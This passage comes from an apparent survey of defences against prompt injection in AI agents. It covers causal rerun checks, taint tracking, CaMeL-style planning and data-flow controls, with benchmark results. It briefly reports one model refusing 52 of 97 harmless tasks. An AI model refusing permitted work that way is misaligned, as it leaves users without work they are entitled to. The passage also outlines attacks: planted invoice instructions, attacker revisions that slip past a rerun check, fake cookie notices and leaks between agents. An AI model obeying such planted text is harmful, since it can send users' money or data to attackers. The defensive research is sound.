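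The researchers think this happens because an attack tool that finds a working method keeps reusing it in different words. Both tools check for variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, which a tool can create by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The model then learns to resist thousands of versions of a few methods. PISmith had broken about twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer, so success on a wide range of tasks doesn't guarantee a wide range of methods either.

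Human attackers also repeat themselves. The Arena removed only exact duplicates, so all 63 nearly identical texts could remain. A developer who trained on the Arena's 8,648 successful attacks without grouping similar ones might have far fewer distinct examples than that number suggests. Meta's SecAlign 70B, though trained specifically to resist prompt injection, was one of the competition's open models, which were generally more vulnerable.

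The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by method and rewards the attack tool for finding new methods. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained this way. One of them also completed slightly more ordinary tasks, 64.95%, up from 61.86%, so it hadn't become safer just by refusing to work. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

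## Measuring and limiting the environment's influence on actions

The organisers of the Arena could tell when an attack had worked because they had chosen the harmful action in advance. The developer of an agent in real use doesn't know in advance which action an attacker will want. When the agent proposes a payment, the developer needs another way to tell whether the payment results from the user's request or from something a stranger wrote.

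### A causal test

One way to measure the environment's influence on an agent's next action is to replace the untrusted observation with a neutral one, keep the rest of the context fixed, and see whether the action changes. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases a defence on this test. For each pending action, the defence checks whether the agent would still propose it if the suspect content were cleaned and nothing else changed.

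Because models sample their output, two runs can differ by chance, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Let $H_t[o]$ be the context with observation $o$ in it, and let $o^0$ be the neutral replacement. The influence of $o$ on an action $a$ is then

$$\log \pi(a \mid H_t[o]) - \log \pi(a \mid H_t[o^0])$$

Suppose planted text raises the chance of a payment to a stranger from 0.1% to 60%. The influence is $\log 600$, or about 6.4. If an action has a 97% chance under the neutral text and 98% under the real one, the influence is about 0.01. He et al. define a quantity of this form in their AttriGuard paper. They note that developers who use a commercial model usually can't see these probabilities and have to rely on rerunning the step.

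Asking the agent to explain itself would take fewer resources, but is considered unsafe because a hijacked model can produce a convincing reason for a harmful action.

### The invoice and noninterference

A restaurant owner asks her agent to pay the amount on an invoice from her wine supplier, which is $480. If someone replaced it with an ordinary invoice for $520, the agent should pay $520. The test would detect influence even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

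A much older idea in computer security would forbid even this. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference: one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does can change what the second group observes. Applied to an agent, with strangers as the first group and the agent's actions as what the second group observes, it requires

$$\pi(a \mid H_t[o]) = \pi(a \mid H_t[o'])$$

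for every action $a$ and every pair of untrusted observations $o$ and $o'$. An agent that met this condition would pay the same sum whatever the invoice said. No supplier could mislead it, but it couldn't do the job either.

A useful condition has to say which parts of the action the invoice may affect. Write the payment as a tool $f$, a payee $p$ and an amount $m$. The owner has chosen the tool and the payee and left only the amount to the invoice, so the condition becomes

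$$\pi(f, p \mid H_t[o]) = \pi(f, p \mid H_t[o'])$$

while $m$ may vary. If the invoice makes the agent send an email instead of a payment, it has changed the control flow. If the payment goes to the wrong account, only the data flow has changed, but the owner has still lost her money. Fixing the sequence of tools is therefore not enough, and the agent also needs a rule for each value.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses "endorsement" to mean permission for less trusted data to influence a protected decision. The owner has endorsed the invoice as a source for the amount. She could also set a limit of $600, so that a false invoice for $4,800 would need her approval.

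Many requests leave more than an amount open. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, the set of everyday agent tasks mentioned earlier, into three groups:

- The request gives the action and all its details, as when a user dictates a new postal address.
- The request gives the action but leaves some details to a document. One user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, and both the amount and the payee are in the file.
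- The request leaves the action itself to a document, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

With no defence, a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases in the to-do-list group, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so these success rates are out of date. But a better model won't remove the cause of the difference between groups, which is that a user who lets the agent choose what to do gives up the easiest way to tell a planted action from a wanted one.

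### Why text is hard to track through a model

Programmers have long used taint tracking to follow untrusted data through ordinary code. The tracker marks each value that comes from outside the program and any value computed from it. For example, if the program adds tax to a marked price, the tracker also marks the total.

Databases can track exactly which records contributed to a result. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a method that gives every input record an identifier and attaches an expression to every result. The expression $b_1 \times p_2$ means that records $b_1$ and $p_2$ jointly produced the result. A rule can then check, without consulting a language model, whether private records contributed to something the agent is about to reveal. But the method has no natural way to represent what happens when a language model transforms the data.

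A model computes each token from all the earlier ones. A strict tracker would therefore mark everything the model writes after it reads one untrusted sentence, including the payee's name that the owner typed. A looser tracker that searches for copied words would miss a translation. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, distinguish three ways in which outside text can reach an action:

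- **Explicit content propagation.** The content reaches the action, perhaps reworded. An Italian invoice for "quattrocentottanta" dollars becomes a payment of 480.
- **Implicit control influence.** The text affects the agent's decision but doesn't appear in the action. A warning that the supplier will close overdue accounts might make the agent pay today instead of on Friday, and nothing in the payment order would show why.
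- **Asynchronous provenance reuse.** The agent stores the content and uses it in a later session, as with the false address for an accountant described earlier.

In ordinary programs, an "if" statement can also let a secret or untrusted value decide what happens next without copying it. An analyst can find that statement in the code, whereas a model's decision takes place in its network weights.

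Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's log after a run. It first builds a graph of where each piece of content came from and where the agent stored it. For each sensitive action, it searches the untrusted sources for content with a similar meaning. If it finds none, it replaces or removes the suspected source and checks whether the agent would still have taken the action. It keeps the record of origin alongside anything the agent saves to memory so that it can connect separate sessions.

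The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they built on 20 agent frameworks. About 92% of the flows it reported were real, and it found about 94% of those present. Its combined score was 0.928 out of 1, compared with 0.522 for Fides, an earlier system that tracks labels on data. The comparison somewhat favours NeuroTaint because the researchers designed the scenarios around the three kinds of flow it detects.

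A reported flow isn't necessarily an attack. NeuroTaint should report that the invoice determined the $480 payment, and the owner should accept that influence. NeuroTaint works only after the event, so it can help an investigator trace a bad payment but can't stop one.

### AttriGuard: running each step twice

AttriGuard turns the causal test into a check that runs before each action. It can't simply swap the invoice for a blank page, because the agent would then have no amount to pay and the legitimate payment would fail the test. He and colleagues instead weaken the observation's power to direct the agent while trying to keep its facts. Each step works as follows:

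1. The agent proposes one or more tool calls from its full context, and AttriGuard holds them back.
2. A helper model rewrites the newest observation. It turns structured data into sentences and commands into reports, so that an order to send a document becomes a statement that the text asks for this. A stricter setting also weakens reasons such as "this payment is required to complete the task".
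3. The same agent receives a copy of the context with the rewritten observations and proposes its next calls again.
4. AttriGuard executes an original call if a matching one appears in the rerun. Otherwise it returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent carries on with the user's task.

In the wine invoice example, the rerun still contains the owner's request and the $480 sum, so the agent should propose the same payment. If the invoice also contained an instruction to pay a stranger, the rerun would include only a report of that instruction, and the agent would have little reason to make that payment.

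The copy used for the rerun includes the agent's real earlier actions. If the rerun started from the beginning, the two runs could differ for harmless reasons, such as the agent checking the calendar before the mail in only one of them, and AttriGuard would wrongly flag the difference as an attack.

Two calls match if they use the same tool with the same values. If only the tool is the same, another model compares the calls in light of the user's request, since two summaries of one email will rarely use identical words. Without this model, AttriGuard blocked more legitimate calls, and an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini completed 64.71% of tasks, down from 70.59%.

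He and colleagues also tried giving the agent only the rewritten text, with no second run. This stopped the attacks too, but the agent completed only 61.76% of tasks, because rewriting can lose details the agent needs. AttriGuard normally gives the agent the original text and uses the rewritten version only for the check.

AttriGuard stopped all four kinds of fixed attack on AgentDojo with each of the four models tested. With weaker rewriting, in which the helper model only turned structured data into sentences, one attack succeeded in 12.17% of cases.

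In the next test, an attacker who knew how AttriGuard worked could revise each attack up to 200 times. The attacks succeeded in four of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and six of 61 with Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit to 500 with Gemini produced no further successes. In some revisions, the attacker tried to get the helper model to leave the planted text unchanged, but no attack succeeded that way.

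All the successful attacks were meant to get the agent to open a certain website. The attacker only had to suggest that the site held more information, so the rewriting had no command to remove, and opening the site looked like a sensible part of the task. A web address can carry private data out when the agent opens it, so an agent with AttriGuard would still need something like OpenAI's check on outgoing links.

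The same weakness limits any causal test. If a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, it will propose the listed actions in both runs, whoever wrote the list. In their AgentDojo tests, He and colleagues left out these cases and attacks that only change the agent's answer. This removed four of the 96 user tasks and 62 of the 944 attack cases in their version of the benchmark. They also expect the method to work less well when an agent reads only code, where facts and commands have the same form.

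Long tasks are another difficulty, because every legitimate call has to pass the check. If AttriGuard had an independent 2% chance of wrongly blocking each call, a task with 18 calls would have about a 30% chance of at least one wrong block ($1 - 0.98^{18} \approx 0.30$). Some of AgentDojo's travel tasks are that long, and the share of travel tasks completed with Llama fell by about 20%. Instead of blocking a doubtful call, He and colleagues suggest asking the user about it.

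AgentSentry reruns steps too, but it looks for changes across several steps because planted text may influence an agent gradually. If an action seems to depend on suspect content, it removes the instructions from that content and lets the agent continue. AgentSentry also recorded no successful attacks on AgentDojo, and it wrongly flagged 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Agents under attack completed 76.1% of their users' tasks on average.

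Both systems depend on models to rewrite text or judge actions, so neither can guarantee its results. Adaptive attackers have defeated many defences that rely on the model alone, so other researchers place the decisive check in ordinary code.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from reaching the model that chooses the actions. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on an idea Willison had proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains its design. For the wine invoice, it would work like this:

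1. **A planning model receives only the owner's request.** It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the invoice.
2. **An interpreter runs the program.** It fetches the invoice and marks it as untrusted.
3. **A quarantined model reads the invoice.** It has no tools. The program asks it for the total due and accepts only a number in reply.
4. **The interpreter checks the payment.** It has recorded where each value came from, and it applies the rules for the payment tool before running it.

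The program might look like this:

```python
invoice = get_latest_invoice("wine supplier")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the total due", invoice, returns=float)
pay(recipient=saved_account("wine supplier"), amount=amount)
```

An instruction in the invoice to pay someone else may well fool the quarantined model. But that model can return only a number, and the program contains no other payment, so the worst result is that the intended supplier receives the wrong amount.

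The records of origin matter when the payee also comes from outside. Willison's 2023 proposal separated planning from reading, but it had no such records. Debenedetti and colleagues illustrated the gap with an example in which a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can change the address, and the agent will send the document to the attacker while still following its plan. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a rule can require approval for any address that the user hasn't already trusted.

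CaMeL calls these records capabilities. They are labels that show a value's source and who may read it, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which carry the right to use a file. *SPA* (2026) relates such rules to two established principles: secret data should not flow to people who lack permission to read it, and untrustworthy data should not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentDojo as 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in four settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. The table shows how two models did when He and colleagues ran most of AgentDojo with no defence, with AttriGuard and with CaMeL.

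| | No defence | AttriGuard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | |
| Tasks completed without attacks, out of 92 | 53 | 62 | 35 |
| Average success rate of four fixed attacks | 16.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Average time per task under attack | 11 seconds | 32 seconds | 165 seconds |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | |
| Tasks completed without attacks, out of 92 | 55 | 50 | 34 |
| Average success rate of four fixed attacks | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
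| Average time per task under attack | 14 seconds | 41 seconds | 105 seconds |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent failed at more than a third of the tasks it could do undefended. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as "comparable" to that of an undefended agent, which doesn't fit these results. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate run in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo*, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models.

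Part of this loss occurs because CaMeL's planner has to write code for a result it has never seen, whereas an ordinary agent can open a file and see how it is organised before deciding what to do next. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output before the planner could do reasonably well. Testing CaMeL without those descriptions would understate how well it can perform.

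Task completion also falls less under CaMeL when the planner is better. On AssetOpsBench, a second test set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The results for those two models also show that AgentDojo is becoming less useful as a test. In a version adapted for several cooperating agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without a defence, so adding one could not have improved that result. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that it may have associated the test environment with attacks.

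### Newer ways to control the flow of data

A company may divide a job among several agents, with one instructing the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. The database contained a planted instruction to also email the data to an outsider.

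The first two agents treated that instruction as data and followed their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, and agents trust the requests they receive. The messaging agent therefore planned two messages and sent the applicants' data to both Julie and the outsider.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Moving from separate protection to multi-CaMeL lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by only a further 3.2 percentage points. These tests used fixed attacks and no rules about values, so they measured only whether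 an attacker could add an action to the plan.

Other designs let the agent plan as it goes. Fides (2025) has the planner choose one action at a time but hides untrusted results from it. *APPA* (2026) keeps strict labels on everything the agent reads, checks each action before it takes effect, and looks for a permitted alternative when a rule blocks an action. Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE, a system from some of the same researchers that allows a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user. It reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most seven percentage points, far less than CaMeL did. The number of tasks lost to data tracking therefore depends a good deal on the design.

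Programming agents pose a further problem because they use a command line. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but a command's effects may depend on files it opens while running. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors the command itself. It records which files and websites the command reads and combines their labels. It holds changes to files in a temporary layer until the command has finished, and it checks each network request before sending it, because a request can't be taken back once sent.

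The labels record whether the data is trustworthy and who may read it. FlowSh allows a network request if everything the agent has read is trustworthy, or if the recipient may read all of it. It therefore intervenes only when an agent has read both untrustworthy text and private data and then contacts someone who may not read that data. This resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but FlowSh checks each request instead of the agent as a whole.

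Kim and colleagues tested FlowSh with GPT-6.2 Sol, a model from November 2026, on 17 office tasks, each run three times. They gave the attacker full control of the model's output once planted text had reached it, so the results didn't depend on how well the model resisted the attacks. With no one available to approve exceptions, all 51 attacks that reached the model succeeded when the agent ran without restrictions, and none of 40 succeeded when it ran with FlowSh.

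The table shows what this cost on harmless tasks, according to the data each task needed.

| What the task had to read | Runs completed if a user could approve exceptions | Runs completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted, public data | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted data, some of it private | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Public data, some of it untrusted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Some untrusted data and some private data | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

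The groups are small, but all the failures occurred where strangers' text and private data met, as they do in a mailbox. The better results with approvals also assume an ideal user who refuses every harmful request and allows all the rest. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that people approve about 93% of the requests from its programming agent. FlowSh helps by requesting approval less often, about 1.2 times per completed task, compared with 6.7 for a system that requested it for every action it couldn't show to be safe.

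FlowSh was also much faster than CaMeL in the earlier tests, adding 17% to 34% to the time a task took. The two figures come from different tasks and models, but they suggest that tracking data need not make an agent many times slower.

### What a fixed plan cannot stop

CaMeL's plan controls which actions are possible, but outside data can still affect which one the agent takes. Suppose the owner asks her agent to pay the wine supplier unless the invoice is marked as paid. The plan then has two branches, and anyone who can edit the invoice can choose between them. The owner wanted the payment to depend on the invoice, but a false "paid" mark would make her miss a payment.

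*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "branch steering" for attacks that manipulate the environment to influence which branch of its plan an agent follows. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through screenshots, which requires the planner to prepare for many more situations. A plan for an AgentDojo task has about five tool calls and four branches on average, while one for a computer task needed about 41 calls and 40 branches. With the most capable models, the adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of unrestricted agents.

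A plan with more branches gives an attacker more paths to choose from. Many websites show a cookie notice, so the planner includes a step to find and close it. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can then get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's site. Because the click was in the plan, the attack doesn't violate the control flow. A rule about values doesn't help much either, because the effect of clicking a point on the screen depends on what is displayed there. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model as a check, and built attacks that targeted the weaknesses of each method.

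CaMeL can record which website a fact came from, but it can't determine whether the fact is true. A false fact, such as the earlier claim that a rival restaurant has closed, can therefore change a recommendation or a summary shown to the user without the agent taking any forbidden action. Detecting a wrong sum on an invoice requires evidence from another source, such as the owner's original wine order.

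The hardest request for a planner that can't read a document is one to follow that document. When a user asks an agent to do everything on her to-do list, CaMeL can't write the plan from the request alone, because the plan depends on the list. If the planner could read the list, whoever wrote the list could choose the agent's actions. The same problem arises when a programmer asks an agent to install a program by following its documentation.

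Ma and colleagues found that attacks on three defences of this general type, including ROPE, succeeded in no more than 11% of such cases. For two of the three, a likely reason is that they often allowed only reading when the request named no action. That protects the user but leaves many tasks on the list undone. A better compromise might be for the agent to show the user the list as a plan and wait for her approval before acting.

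Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's security policies, a burden Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. Willison is nervous about any system that requires users to think about such policies, because even he finds that hard.

### Whether useful information and the attack surface are the same

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 article by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier in Schneier on Security, applies a model of how fighter pilots make decisions to AI agents. In this model, a pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. A pilot's radar was hard to deceive, but an agent on the web gets many of its observations directly from possible adversaries. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that the agent's main advantage, its access to web-scale information, "is identical to the attack surface".

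An agent can receive the data it needs and malicious instructions through the same channel. A wine supplier's invoice, for example, contains the amount the agent has to pay and may also contain an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent that never opened invoices would be safe from instructions hidden in them, but it couldn't pay the supplier.

But an attack surface also depends on what an attacker can do through a channel, and that can change while the information stays the same. An unrestricted agent that reads a hostile invoice might send money to any account. With CaMeL and a $600 limit, an agent that reads the same invoice can pay at most $600, and only to the wine supplier, so a thief who forged the invoice would gain nothing. On AgentDojo, none of the fixed attacks succeeded against CaMeL agents, even though these agents had the same documents available as undefended ones.

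The tasks that CaMeL failed to complete partly support the argument. Some of an agent's usefulness comes from letting what it reads change its plan, and a defence that prevents this loses some of that usefulness. With the to-do list, the text that makes the agent useful is also the text that chooses its actions. With the invoice, this is true only of the amount. The argument is therefore stronger the more the user leaves for outside text to decide.

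In CaMeL, neither model both has tools and reads untrusted text, so using a second model reduces what an attacker can reach. Raghavan and Schneier also dismiss using separate models, arguing that this doubles the attack surface, which would be a fair objection if both models had tools and read untrusted text. A system can easily lose CaMeL's advantage when it passes text from one model to another, as happened with the messaging agent that emailed the applicants' data.

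The more persuasive argument is that integrity has to be part of a system's architecture and can't be added later. The strongest results here come from systems that decide in advance where untrusted text may go. The claim that an agent can have only two of the qualities fast, smart and secure is too strong, because FlowSh gave up some of each without losing any of them entirely.

### Dropping to the writer's privileges

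David C recommends a strict rule for limiting influence, under which an agent that reads someone's text drops to that person's privileges. After reading the wine supplier's invoice, the owner's agent would have no more right than the supplier to pay from her account, so the task would fail.

Reading more text can only make this worse. If $P_0$ is the set of things the user may do and $P_i$ is what the writer of text $i$ may do, an agent that has read $k$ texts keeps only

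$$P = P_0 \cap P_1 \cap \dots \cap P_k$$

FlowSh combines read permissions in the same way. If one document is for Ann, Ben and Carla and another is for Ben, Carla and Dev, only Ben and Carla may read something based on both. This rule is sensible for private documents within a company, but when applied to the power to act, it leaves the agent permitted to do almost nothing after one message from a stranger.

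Kim and colleagues' tests give a rough idea of how much work such restrictions prevent. They included a cruder system that treated the output of every command and file as both untrusted and private, whatever its source. With no one to approve exceptions, the agent completed 18 of 51 runs of the office tasks under this system, compared with 30 under FlowSh and 48 with no restrictions. Identifying which text really came from a stranger let the agent complete more runs, but many still needed either a person's approval or a less strict rule.

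CaMeL suggests a better way to apply the rule. The model that reads the invoice loses all its privileges, as the rule requires, but the owner's program can still pay. The supplier's text then affects only the amount of the payment, which the owner has chosen to allow. The rule is a good default for any model that reads strangers' text, if the user can make narrow exceptions for particular values.

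The system also has to identify who wrote the text. FlowSh assigns one label to everything from a website, so it can't distinguish a maintainer's message on GitHub from a stranger's. Labeling all of GitHub as trusted would have covered the bug report that may have started the attack on Cline, but labeling it all as untrusted would also take away the authority of the maintainers' instructions.
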